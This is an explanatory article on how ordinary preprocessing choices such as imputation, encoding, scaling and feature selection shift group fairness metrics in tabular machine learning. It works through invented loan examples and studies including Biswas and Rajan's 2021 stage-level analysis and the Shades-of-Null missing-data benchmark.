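# How data preprocessing choices change group fairness in tabular machine learning

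## What is a preprocessing pipeline, and how is group fairness measured?

Data preprocessing turns a raw table into one that a learning algorithm can use, by filling gaps, rescaling numbers, replacing words with numbers, or dropping columns. Group fairness is measured by statistically comparing groups of people, such as women and men, on the predictions they receive and how often those predictions are wrong. The classifier, the algorithm that sorts people into categories such as good and bad credit risks, works only on the prepared table, so preparing the table differently can change the decision about the same person. Most fairness research has nevertheless focused on the classifier. *Fair Preprocessing* (Biswas and Rajan, 2021) gives an example from a German credit dataset. Women received the "good credit" prediction 0.5 percentage points more often than men when the preprocessing included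 two common column-reducing steps, and 11.7 points less often when it didn't.

### One applicant, from raw row to prediction

In this example, a bank has a table with one row per past borrower and a final column for whether the borrower repaid. The columns follow *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a public dataset from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. A fictional new applicant wants to borrow 3,000 marks over 24 months for a used car. She is 29, rents her home, has a skilled job and left the savings question blank.

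A pipeline is a series of preparation stages followed by a classifier. Each stage works on the output of the one before it, so the order matters.

A cleaning rule might drop every past borrower with a blank cell. The applicant still needs an answer if her own row has a blank, so imputation fills it with an estimate, perhaps the most common answer among past borrowers. Encoding turns her words into numbers. One-hot encoding, for example, replaces the housing column with three columns (rent, own, free) that hold 1, 0 and 0 for her. Binning may replace her exact age with a band such as 25 to 34. Feature creation adds a column calculated from others, such as the amount borrowed per month of the loan. Scaling makes columns comparable, typically by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If past loans averaged 20 months with a standard deviation of 10, her 24 becomes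 0.4. Feature selection keeps only the columns most closely related to repayment, while principal component analysis (PCA) combines many columns into a few new ones that keep most of the variation. The classifier turns her processed row into a score, and a score above a cut-off, often 0.5, becomes the prediction "good".

Class balancing repeats, deletes or synthesises rows in the training table so that the numbers of good and bad borrowers are closer to equal. *Common pitfalls*, part of the documentation for the tidymodels packages in R, states that resampling should be applied only to the training data, and the software skips the step when it makes predictions. Balancing therefore leaves her row unchanged, but it can still change her result because it changes the classifier.

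Most of the other stages can be fitted and applied. Fitting a stage means learning values from the training data, such as the average, the standard deviation, the most common answer or the list of columns to keep. Applying it means using those values, unchanged, on any row. Biswas and Rajan took their definition of a pipeline from scikit-learn, a Python library whose manual describes the sequence in the chapter *Pipelines and composite estimators*. To fit a pipeline, the software fits the first stage, uses it to transform the table, passes the result to the next stage and continues until it has fitted the classifier. To predict, it applies the fitted stages without refitting them.

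The experimenter holds back the test rows to check the finished model, so they must not be used in the fitting. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls* demonstrates why with 200 rows, 10,000 columns of random numbers and random labels, so there is nothing to learn. Selecting the 25 "best" columns from all the rows before splitting the table gives an apparent test accuracy of 76%, while selecting them from the training rows alone gives 50%, the same as guessing. Forgetting to apply a stage to the test data also hurts performance. In another scikit-learn example, a model trained on scaled data has a mean squared error of 62.8 on unscaled test data, against 0.9 when the test data are scaled the same way.

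The pipeline fills in the applicant's missing savings entry with the most common answer among past borrowers, so if most of them were men, the value largely reflects men's answers. Suppose that value gives her a score of 0.52, while a separate category for "unknown" would have given her 0.48. She gets the loan under the first pipeline but not the second, although neither she nor the bank's learning algorithm has changed. When decisions change like this for one group more than another, the measured gap between the groups also changes. German Credit has no blank cells, and its savings column uses one code for both "unknown" and "no savings account", so whoever prepared the dataset had already chosen how to handle unknown savings.

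### Ordinary stages and methods built to reduce bias

The word "preprocessing" has a second meaning in the fairness literature. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, uses it for bias-reducing methods that modify the training data, one of three families of such methods. Its examples are reweighting, resampling and learning a new representation that obscures sensitive information. The FairPrep benchmark in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) compares methods of this kind on tabular data. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes any step before training that influences fairness.

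An ordinary preprocessing stage is included for a reason other than reducing bias, usually because the algorithm cannot handle text or missing values, or because the model predicts better with it. Ordinary stages differ from bias-reduction methods more in purpose than in technique. For example, nearly the same code can even out the numbers of good and bad borrowers, which is ordinary class balancing, or the numbers of men and women among the good borrowers, which is a method for reducing bias.

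The difference between purpose-built fairness methods and ordinary pipeline choices can matter legally. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes the case of Upstart, an American consumer lender. In 2020 Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax to an investigation of its lending model, which used details of applicants' education. The investigators found a legally relevant gap in selection rates between Black and white applicants. They avoided purpose-built fairness methods, apparently because using race to shape a model's behaviour carries legal risks, and turned to feature selection. They built models on many combinations of columns and measured the racial gap for each. They found a less discriminatory model that performed somewhat worse, but the search took so long that Upstart had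 updated its own model before it ended.

### The metrics on 200 invented applicants

Suppose a pipeline makes predictions for 200 loan applicants, 100 in each of two groups. Studies call the group they assume is advantaged in the dataset "privileged" and the comparison group "unprivileged". The favourable prediction is the one an applicant would want, which here is approval. "Qualified" means that the applicant would repay the loan.

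| | Privileged | Unprivileged |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, approved (true positives) | 45 | 32 |
| Qualified, refused (false negatives) | 5 | 8 |
| Unqualified, approved (false positives) | 15 | 12 |
| Unqualified, refused (true negatives) | 35 | 48 |
| Approval rate | 60/100 = 0.60 | 44/100 = 0.44 |
| True positive rate | 45/50 = 0.90 | 32/40 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 15/50 = 0.30 | 12/60 = 0.20 |
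| False negative rate | 5/50 = 0.10 | 8/40 = 0.20 |
| Precision | 45/60 = 0.75 | 32/44 = 0.73 |

All the usual metrics come from these rates. In the next table a "gap" is always the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's.

| Metric | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference (SPD) | gap in approval rate | −0.16 |
| Equal opportunity difference (EOD) | gap in true positive rate | −0.10 |
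| Average odds difference (AOD) | mean of the gaps in true and false positive rate | −0.10 |
| Equalized odds difference | larger of those same two gaps, ignoring sign | 0.10 |
| Error rate difference (ERD) | gap in false positive rate plus gap in false negative rate | 0 |
| Predictive parity | holds if the gap in precision is 0 | −0.02 |

SPD compares the two groups' approval rates regardless of who is qualified, while EOD compares them only among qualified people. EOD comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which argues that people who would repay a loan should have an equal opportunity to get one. The paper's stricter condition, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates. The equalized odds difference measures the distance from that condition, and Fairlearn, an open-source fairness library, computes it as the larger of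 the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. Predictive parity requires approvals to be correct equally often in both groups, which is very nearly the case here.

The same 200 predictions show a gap of 16, 10, 2 or 0 points, depending on the metric. The zero, which comes from ERD, calls for caution because it hides two differences. In the unprivileged group, the bank wrongly approves a smaller share of unqualified people and wrongly refuses a larger share of qualified people. Both differences mean fewer approvals for that group, but they have opposite signs in ERD and cancel. AOD can also hide differences, since a true positive rate gap of −0.10 and a false positive rate gap of +0.10 would average to zero. When Fairlearn contributors discussed adding average odds, one objected that a very low false positive rate could "make up" for a very high false negative rate, and advised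 people to compute the two separately. That seems right, at least when a combined metric is close to zero.

For SPD, EOD and AOD, a negative value means the privileged group has the advantage, and a positive value means the unprivileged group does. For ERD, however, a positive value means more errors for the unprivileged group. The equalized odds difference runs from 0 to 1 and does not show direction. Direction matters in work on preprocessing because adding a stage can reverse which group has the advantage without changing the absolute gap, as when SPD moves from −0.10 to +0.10.

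Not all papers follow these conventions. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports absolute gaps and uses "EOD" for equalized odds. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, uses "error rate difference" for the gap in the overall share of wrong predictions. That share is 20 in 100 for both invented groups, so the difference is 0 under either definition, but the two definitions can differ on other data. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) presents its group metrics as ratios. The ratio of approval rates for the invented groups is 0.44/0.60, or 0.73, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the "80% rule" that Hardt and colleagues mention from the legal literature.

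The word "positive" can also be confusing, because it doesn't always refer to the favourable outcome. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) studies predictions of whether criminal defendants will reoffend, and uses reoffending as the positive label. A false positive is then a person rated high-risk who would not have reoffended. If the favourable prediction were the positive one, the same person would be a false negative.

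### Why the choice of metric is a value judgement

A perfect classifier would approve only the 50 qualified people in the privileged group and the 40 in the unprivileged group. Every metric in the table would then be zero except SPD, which would be −0.10. Hardt and colleagues object to statistical parity because it rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups differ in the share of people who qualify. They add that the bank could satisfy statistical parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Someone who thinks the difference in qualification results from past unfairness, or who doubts the records of who repaid, may find the first objection unpersuasive.

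More data or a better algorithm will not generally dissolve the disagreement. Chouldechova derives an identity that ties the rates together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is precision, and p is the share of the group that is truly positive. If both invented groups have a precision of 0.75 and a false negative rate of 0.10, the false positive rate must be 0.30 for the privileged group, with p = 0.5, and 0.20 for the unprivileged group, with p = 0.4. Groups with equal precision must differ in at least one error rate unless they have the same p or neither has any false positives.

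The two sides in the public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, used different measures of fairness. The news organisation ProPublica showed that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. Both claims were accurate. In Chouldechova's sample, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any cut-off that made high-risk ratings correct equally often for both had to produce different error rates for the two groups.

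Which inequality to accept depends partly on one's role in the decision. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) observes that predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker, who bears the consequences of the selection, and balanced error rates more to applicants. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the arithmetic is consistent with that view.

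### Four datasets

Much of the experimental evidence on preprocessing comes from a few public datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that the three most used datasets were Adult (118 articles), COMPAS (81) and German Credit (35). Titanic is less common. Biswas and Rajan took it from pipelines on the data science site Kaggle.

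- German Credit has 1,000 borrowers and 20 features, and the task is to predict good or bad credit risk; many studies compare men and women in it, although Fabris and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably recover sex from the data.
- Adult holds answers to the US Current Population Survey of March 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- COMPAS, here the name of a dataset as well as the tool, covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the tool scored in 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict whether they reoffend within two years.
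- Titanic lists 891 of the ship's passengers, and the task is to predict who survived, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

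## How is the fairness effect of a single stage measured?

The basic method is to train a pipeline twice, once with the stage and once without it, and compare the two sets of predictions for the same test people. For example, to see how scaling affects its loan decisions, the bank splits its past borrowers into training and test rows, trains one pipeline with the scaler and one without, and runs every test row through both. If a person's two predictions differ, the cause is either the scaler or a random choice during training.

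Each pipeline needs to be trained separately. If the bank removed the scaler from a trained pipeline, the mismatch between scaled training rows and unscaled test rows would itself change many predictions. Retraining also lets the later stages adapt. PCA, for instance, finds different combinations of columns when the columns are on different scales, so the measured effect of the scaler includes its effect through PCA. Stages that drop rows can do so in the training table, but if they also drop people from the test set, the two pipelines no longer make predictions for the same people.

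### Counting the predictions that change

In 2019 Gonzalez Zelaya proposed volatility, the share of individual predictions that change when a preprocessing stage is included or left out. The purpose was to explain models better, since most research on explaining models looks at the finished model, although many decisions that affect its predictions are made during preprocessing. The first experiments measured the volatility of rebalancing the training set on two public datasets, German Credit and Students' Academic Performance. Rebalancing is a convenient stage to start with because every changed prediction comes from a changed classifier. The longer-term goal was to find characteristics that predict volatility for any dataset and any stage.

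We can learn little about fairness from volatility alone. Suppose the bank adds a stage that changes 44 of the predictions for the same 200 invented applicants, 100 in each group.

| | Privileged | Unprivileged |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without the stage | 60 | 44 |
| Newly approved | 10 | 12 |
| Newly refused | 10 | 12 |
| Approved with the stage | 60 | 44 |

Volatility is 44/200, or 22%, but SPD is −0.16 both before and after. The 22 people who lost their loans might still have reason to complain, and other metrics can change a lot. Suppose the 12 newly refused people in the unprivileged group were all qualified, the 12 newly approved were all unqualified, and the changes in the privileged group involved only unqualified people. The unprivileged group's true positive rate then falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and EOD goes from −0.10 to −0.40. Wrong predictions in that group rise from 20 to 44.

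A different stage might change only eight predictions, all from refused to approved in the unprivileged group. Volatility is then 4%, but SPD halves, from −0.16 to −0.08.

Low volatility does limit the effect. If no predictions change, none of the group metrics can change. With two groups of equal size, SPD can change by at most twice the volatility. The limit is much looser when one group is small. If the unprivileged group makes up a tenth of the test set, a volatility of 1% can change SPD by 10 points.

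*Towards Extending XAI for Full Data Science Pipelines* (Geisler and Binnig, 2024) also constructs variations of a pipeline, but compares feature importance, meaning how heavily the trained model relies on each column. One of its measures, immediate impact, is what the pipeline gains or loses from adding a step at that particular point. This could help a developer work out why predictions changed, but it doesn't show whose predictions changed, so it can't replace a comparison between groups.

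### Giving each change a direction

In their 2021 study, Biswas and Rajan also compared predictions with and without a stage, but they argued that volatility doesn't capture fairness because a stage can change many predictions while keeping them fair. They recorded the direction of each change and counted the changes separately for each group.

Their stage metric for SPD gives each person in the test set a score of +1 if the stage turns an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if the prediction stays the same. The metric is the unprivileged group's average score minus the privileged group's.

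The formula looks as if it measures something new, but it reduces to a simple subtraction. Write a favourable prediction as 1 and an unfavourable one as 0. A person's score is then just the prediction with the stage minus the prediction without it. The average of those scores over a group is the group's approval rate with the stage minus its approval rate without it. If U and P stand for the approval rates of the unprivileged and privileged groups, then:

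stage metric = (U with − U without) − (P with − P without)

= (U with − P with) − (U without − P without)

= SPD with the stage − SPD without the stage

This is exact for any two pipelines that predict for the same test people. It also holds when results are averaged over repeated runs, as long as both pipelines take part in every run. The stage metric can therefore be calculated from the SPD values published before and after adding a stage. Following individuals from one pipeline to the other is still useful for measuring volatility, which can't be calculated from the two SPD values.

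Each of the other three stage metrics also equals the fairness metric with the stage minus the same metric without it. The one for EOD uses the same scores but counts only people whose true label is favourable. For AOD, Biswas and Rajan average the changes in true positives and false positives, each divided by the number of people who could have had that outcome. For ERD, they add the changes in false positives and false negatives.

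Of Biswas and Rajan's four measures, only the SPD version needs no "oracle", a software-testing term for a source of correct answers. The formulas for the other three use the true label of every person in the test set. Biswas and Rajan nevertheless present needing no oracle as an advantage of their measures in general.

The four metrics also overlap, and reporting a stage's effect on ERD adds no information once its effects on EOD and AOD are known. Let t be the change a stage makes to the gap in true positive rate, and f the change it makes to the gap in false positive rate. The effect on EOD is t, the effect on AOD is (t + f)/2, and the effect on ERD is f − t, because a group's false negative rate is 1 minus its true positive rate. The ERD effect is therefore always twice the difference between the AOD effect and the EOD effect.

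In one of Biswas and Rajan's pipelines, which used PCA and standard scaling on Adult, the ERD effect of both stages was positive while the other three effects were negative. Biswas and Rajan attribute this to ERD alone accounting for false negatives, but EOD and AOD also account for them, with the opposite sign. When the other effects are negative, the ERD effect is positive if the true positive gap moves further against the unprivileged group than the false positive gap does. Biswas and Rajan generally read positive values as favouring the unprivileged group, which is wrong for ERD here because the positive sign reflects qualified people losing favourable predictions.

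The subtraction shows the direction of a change only if the metric is signed, so a study of absolute gaps can miss a switch from favouring one group to favouring the other. González Zelaya (2022) uses absolute gaps in the doctoral thesis *Fairness-Aware Data Preprocessing for Classification Tasks* to address a slightly different question, whether it matters which option a developer picks within a type of stage. The experiment trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on Adult, using one preprocessing option at a time from six encoders, three imputers and several scaling, resampling and feature selection options. It repeated a four-way split of the data 128 times. The choice of encoder and the choice of scaler made a statistically detectable difference to accuracy and to all three fairness metrics, while the choice of imputer made no detectable difference to any of them. With so many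 repeats, a test like this can detect very small differences, and it doesn't show which group gained, so it complements the stage metrics but can't replace them.

### The 2021 study

Biswas and Rajan applied their metrics to 69 stages in 37 pipelines. They started with 40 Kaggle models they had collected for an earlier study and dropped eight because their data were spread over several files and the models didn't all use the same ones. They kept the other 32 and added three pipelines from Yang and colleagues and two that Gonzalez Zelaya had used to study volatility on German Credit.

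| Dataset | Pipelines |
|---|---|
| German Credit | 10 |
| Adult | 10 |
| Bank Marketing | 8 |
| Titanic | 8 |
| COMPAS | 1 |

The Bank Marketing dataset describes 41,188 people a bank contacted in a marketing campaign, and the task is to predict who will open a term deposit. Five of the six stages in the COMPAS pipeline had no measurable effect on fairness.

For each stage, Biswas and Rajan randomly split the rows into a training set (70%) and a test set (30%). They trained the pipeline with and without the stage on the same training set, keeping the other stages in their original order, and compared both sets of predictions with the true labels. They fitted stages such as PCA on the training rows only. They ran each comparison ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation of every metric. The standard deviation matters because effects of +0.05 in five runs and −0.05 in the other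 five would average to zero. A later section considers how much of the variation is due to chance.

Real pipelines combine stages in ways that people actually chose, so their results are more relevant to practice than tests of isolated stages would be. But the mix of stages is uneven, and the pipelines differ in many ways at once. For example, two of the Bank Marketing pipelines have standard scaling as their only listed stage, yet their F1 scores (which combine precision and the true positive rate) are 0.33 and 0.23. Something other than the listed stage must account for the difference. Comparing each pipeline with a copy of itself, rather than with other pipelines, avoids this problem.

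A pipeline with text columns usually fails without an encoder, so Biswas and Rajan replaced the encoder with a reference encoder instead of removing it. They tried the encoders in scikit-learn, concluded that one-hot encoding showed no bias, and used it as the reference. The effect of label encoding, which gives each category a single whole number, is therefore SPD with label encoding minus SPD with one-hot encoding.

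The conclusion about one-hot encoding can't be true in general, because swapping the stage and the reference only reverses the sign of the effect. In one German Credit pipeline, label encoding had a positive effect relative to one-hot encoding, so one-hot encoding had an equally large negative effect relative to label encoding. One-hot encoding is still a sensible reference because it doesn't impose an order on categories that have none. But an encoder's effect is always relative to another encoder, so readers need to know which two were compared.

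### Feature selection on German Credit

The German Credit example from the first section shows how the arithmetic works. Its pipeline applies PCA and then scikit-learn's feature selection stage, SelectKBest, which therefore selects from the combined columns that PCA made.

Biswas and Rajan found that SelectKBest moved 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men from a favourable to an unfavourable prediction. The rates of change are −0.011 and −0.036, and the stage effect is

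−0.011 − (−0.036) = +0.025

Assuming the figures come from the same runs, we can calculate the SPD of the pipeline with PCA alone from the identity and the SPD values already given for the pipelines with both stages and with neither.

| Pipeline | SPD |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | −0.117 |
| PCA alone | −0.020 (calculated) |
| PCA, then SelectKBest | 0.005 |

SelectKBest accounts for 0.025 of the total change of 0.122, about a fifth, and adding PCA accounts for the rest. The shares could differ if SelectKBest had been added first, since the effects of stages are not necessarily additive.

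The positive sign means that SelectKBest shifted the comparison in women's favour. Women's approval rate fell, but men's fell further. A 30% test set has 300 borrowers, and about 31% of the borrowers in German Credit are recorded as women, so these drops correspond to only about one woman and seven men per run.

### "Local" and "global" fairness

Biswas and Rajan call the fairness of a stage "local" and the fairness of the whole pipeline "global", and say that the two can differ. By the identity, however, a stage's local value always equals the change in the global value from adding that stage. If published figures for the local value and that change disagree, the likely reasons are rounding, different data splits, or a comparison with a different pipeline.

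A stage's effect on SPD and the pipeline's final SPD can favour different groups. For instance, a stage that raises SPD from −0.20 to −0.15 has an effect of +0.05, which favours the unprivileged group, but the pipeline as a whole still favours the privileged group.

Calling a stage fair or unfair can be misleading. Biswas and Rajan treat a stage as fair when its metric is very close to zero. By that standard, a stage that moves SPD from −0.12 to 0 is unfair and one that leaves it at −0.12 is fair, though most people who care about statistical parity would prefer the first pipeline. It seems better to call a stage's effect positive or negative and to give the pipeline's SPD before and after the stage.

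### Comparing fairness with accuracy

The same comparison can measure a stage's effect on accuracy, which is the accuracy with the stage minus the accuracy without it. This difference equals the share of predictions that the stage corrects minus the share that it makes wrong. Comparing the effects on fairness and accuracy helps distinguish a stage that narrows a gap by improving predictions from one that narrows it by making them worse.

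German Credit shows why this is worth doing. Biswas and Rajan report accuracies of 0.64 and 0.66 for the two of its ten pipelines that use PCA followed by SelectKBest. Since 700 of the 1,000 borrowers are good risks, a bank that approved everybody would be right about 70% of the time and would have an SPD of exactly 0. An SPD of 0.005 for a pipeline with these stages is therefore unimpressive if the bank also wants to predict repayment.

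A third German Credit pipeline, with PCA as its only stage, has an accuracy of 0.73, which is seven to nine percentage points higher than the pipelines with SelectKBest. SelectKBest may not be the reason for the gap, because the pipelines may also differ in their classifiers and settings. On Titanic, a pipeline with custom features and imputation has an accuracy of 0.80, and one that also lists a feature selection stage has 0.81. This gain may not be due to feature selection, for the same reason.

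Biswas and Rajan report an accuracy of 0.60 and an F1 score of 0.81 for an undersampling pipeline, but at least one of these figures is probably a misprint. When 40% of predictions are wrong, F1 can't exceed 0.75. It is highest when every correct prediction is a true positive, which gives 2 × 0.60 / (2 × 0.60 + 0.40) = 0.75.

### What "causal" means here

Biswas and Rajan call their method causal because it involves an intervention, in which they change one stage, hold everything else equal and observe what happens to the predictions. The term is reasonable, and the evidence is stronger than a correlation across pipelines would be. An experimenter can run both versions of a pipeline on the same person, which is impossible for most causal questions about people, such as whether a treatment helped a patient.

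However, the causal claim is about the software. Including SelectKBest changed the predictions of this pipeline, with this classifier and this dataset, but it may not have the same effect elsewhere. The stage metric also doesn't identify the mechanism. SelectKBest might have discarded information that mattered more for men, or changed the score of everyone near the cut-off, and the metric would be the same in either case.

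The method also doesn't test whether a person's sex causes the prediction. To test that, the experimenter has to change the person's data instead of the pipeline. The thesis by González Zelaya describes one such test, proxy fairness. It sets the sensitive attribute of every test person to the unprivileged group, then to the privileged group, and compares the shares of favourable predictions. A classifier that doesn't take the sex column as input always passes, even if it relies on a job or housing column that differs greatly between women and men. A stage could therefore widen SPD through those columns without affecting the test result.

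Counterfactual fairness is more demanding. A prediction meets it if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, including any effects of that membership on job, income and so on. Checking this requires a causal model of how the columns influence each other, which experts usually build. González Zelaya points out that the same dataset can have several possible causal models, which can lead to different verdicts on fairness.

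*From Correlation to Causation* (2025) applies these approaches to individual preprocessing stages, using the same five datasets as Biswas and Rajan. It extends SPD, EOD, AOD and ERD to causal and counterfactual versions, partly through propensity score matching, which compares people from different groups who otherwise have similar characteristics. The study finds that the ordinary statistical metrics often miss unfairness to individuals or unfairness through particular pathways. Researchers can use such methods to study questions that a with-and-without comparison leaves open, but the results depend on which characteristics they match on or which causal model they adopt. They can measure the simple stage effect without making either choice, using only two trained pipelines and a test set with group labels, plus true labels for every metric except SPD.

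## What happens when incomplete rows are dropped or filled in?

Many classifiers can't process blank cells, so before training on an incomplete table, developers usually delete the affected rows or fill in the blanks. As with encoders, the effect of one method can therefore only be measured against another. The effect also depends on why the values are missing, which is seldom clear from the table.

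### Three missingness mechanisms

Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the chance that a value is missing, a scheme Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with job applicants who may leave out their salary.

- Salaries are missing completely at random if everyone has the same chance of a blank, for example because clerks lose some entries by accident.
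- Salaries are missing at random if the chance depends only on columns that are filled in. Women who suspect pay discrimination may withhold their salary more often than men do, while high-earning and low-earning women withhold it equally often.
- Salaries are missing not at random if the chance depends on the salary itself, even among people who are alike in the other columns. Applicants with low salaries may withhold them in the hope of a better offer.

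The term "missing at random" is confusing because it can apply even when one group has many more blanks than another. A statistical test can reject the assumption that values are missing completely at random, but no test can distinguish "missing at random" from "missing not at random", because it would need the missing values.

*Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri et al., 2019) ran such a test on Adult, COMPAS and Titanic. The test checks whether people with blanks differ on average in their other columns, and it rejected the hypothesis that values were missing completely at random in all three datasets. In Adult, the blanks are in occupation (6% of rows), type of employer (6%) and native country (2%), and most people with no employer type listed have no occupation listed either. All three columns seem closely related to sex or race. Popular fairness libraries deleted incomplete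 rows or columns, or were designed for data with the blanks already removed. As a result, much of the early fairness literature left these people out of its results.

### A worked case with 1,000 incomes

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank. The privileged group has 800 people with a mean income of 50,000, and 5% of their incomes are missing. The unprivileged group has 200 people with a mean income of 30,000, and 20% of their incomes are missing. Each group therefore has 40 missing incomes. Within each group, whether an income is missing is unrelated to its amount, so the incomes are missing at random.

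Deleting the incomplete rows leaves 760 privileged and 160 unprivileged people, so the unprivileged share falls from 20% to 17.4%. The mean income in each group stays the same, but the classifier loses a fifth of its data on the unprivileged group and only a twentieth of its data on the privileged group. If low earners in a group had been more likely to leave the blank, deletion would also have made that group look richer than it is.

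Filling in the blanks keeps everyone. The mean of the 920 known incomes is

(760 × 50,000 + 160 × 30,000) / 920 ≈ 46,500

If the bank approves everyone with an income above 40,000, it will approve all 80 people when their missing incomes are filled in with this overall mean. With group means, it will approve the 40 privileged people and refuse the 40 unprivileged people.

To see how the fairness metrics change, suppose 80% of the privileged group and 20% of the unprivileged group actually earn more than 40,000, and that these people count as qualified.

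| Incomes used | Approved, privileged | Approved, unprivileged | SPD | EOD | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True incomes | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Blanks filled with overall mean | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.45 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Blanks filled with group means | 0.81 | 0.16 | −0.65 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

Filling in missing incomes with the overall mean narrows SPD because 32 unprivileged people who earn too little are approved. Using group means widens it because eight who earn enough are refused. Neither method reproduces the result for the true incomes. Which mistake is worse depends on the purpose of the decision.

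A real classifier uses many columns and learns its own rule, so the effects are usually smaller and harder to predict. Imputation also changes that rule. Imputing the overall mean records 40 unprivileged people, whose actual incomes average 30,000, as earning 46,500 in the training table, but keeps their actual repayment records. If people who earn 30,000 repay less often than people who earn 46,500, the classifier will underestimate how often people who earn 46,500 repay.

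### Row removal on Titanic, Adult and COMPAS

Two datasets in Biswas and Rajan's 2021 study had missing values, in 20.2% of Titanic rows and 7.4% of Adult rows. Two Titanic pipelines deleted the incomplete rows. Two others filled them in, one with means and the other with medians and most common values. Deletion introduced bias, and the pipelines that filled in values were fairer. Biswas and Rajan's explanation is that minority groups often have more missing values, so deleting incomplete rows makes these groups scarcer in the training data.

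This is weak evidence against deletion because the four pipelines also differed in other ways, including the features they created. A controlled test would swap deletion for imputation within one pipeline. Biswas and Rajan also used a reference stage only for encoders, so the pipelines without a missing-value stage must have handled missing values some other way, and the measured effect depends on how they did so. They cite earlier research for the claim that minorities have more missing values, instead of counting the missing values for women and men in the Titanic data.

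One of the Adult pipelines filled in missing values. This stage changed accuracy and F1 by no more than 0.005, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have thought it harmless, but its effect on fairness was more than very small. That was true of only one other stage that changed performance so little.

Pipelines can also filter out people for reasons other than missing values. The COMPAS pipeline follows ProPublica's analysis and keeps only defendants screened within 30 days of their arrest. Yang and colleagues had shown that the pipeline removes a larger proportion of men than of women. Biswas and Rajan found that the filter changed every fairness metric by less than 0.005, in a pipeline with a statistical parity difference (SPD) of −0.102, and concluded that it does not cause unfairness. However, their sensitive attribute for COMPAS was race, so whether the filter affects fairness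 between men and women remains open.

The tiny effect shows that removing more people from one group than another can leave the predictions almost unchanged. If the people who remain resemble those who were removed, the classifier learns nearly the same rule from fewer rows.

### Are incomplete rows "fairer"?

In 2019, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared the statistical parity difference (SPD) of rows with and without missing values. They reported that the incomplete rows were "usually fairer than the rest" and took this as a reason to keep them. Later researchers have disputed their claim.

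Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026), in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, point out that the incomplete rows may come from people who seldom get the favourable outcome, whichever group they belong to. Suppose that 50% of men and 30% of women with complete rows have a favourable label, against 15% of men and 10% of women with incomplete rows. The gap is 20 points in the complete rows and 5 in the incomplete ones, but it is smaller only because so few people with incomplete rows have a favourable label. Arif Khan and colleagues object that fairness is a property of a model, not of rows, and reinterpret the finding as a sign that deletion can make models less fair. That doesn't follow either, since a model trained without those rows could have a wider or a narrower gap. In a 2021 version of the work, as Bhatti and colleagues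 summarise it, imputation gave lower fairness and higher accuracy than deletion.

Bhatti and colleagues also describe an experiment by Caton, Malisetty and Haas (2022), who removed between 1% and 10% of values completely at random from three benchmark datasets. The imputation method and the classifier both significantly affected fairness, and the effect of the imputation method depended on the classifier. The percentage of missing values made no significant difference within that range. Caton and colleagues pooled the results from the three datasets, which could have hidden opposite effects in different datasets.

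### The Shades-of-Null evaluation

Arif Khan and colleagues built a much larger benchmark, Shades-of-Null. They combined 15 ways of handling missing values, seven datasets and six types of classifier into 29,736 pipelines. The datasets range from 952 to 302,640 rows and cover lending, hiring, education, marketing and health.

They began with complete tables and removed values in 30% of the training and test sets, based on plausible assumptions about who withholds which information. In a diabetes dataset, for example, the "at random" version removed family history for 20% of women and 10% of men. The "not at random" version removed it for 25% of people with diabetes in the family and 5% of people without. A fourth version mixed all three mechanisms.

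The 15 techniques included deletion, filling blanks with medians and most common values, missForest (which predicts each missing value with random forests) and several deep learning methods. Unlike the others, BoostClean chooses how to repair the data while it trains the classifier. For datasets with two sensitive attributes, the study compared people disadvantaged on both, such as non-White women, with everyone else.

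The main fairness measure was the gap in true positive rate (EOD). Apart from BoostClean, the techniques generally left this gap close to its value for a classifier trained on the complete data, whether that value was near 0 or as large as 0.2. The mechanism made little difference as long as it was the same in training and testing. BoostClean changed the gap, sometimes making it worse.

| Dataset | Gap with complete data | Gap with BoostClean |
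|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.10 | about 0 |
| Bank marketing | 0.20 | about 0.10 |
| Law school | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Heart disease | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The improvement on the income data had a price, since BoostClean's F1 there was 0.08 lower than that of the other methods.

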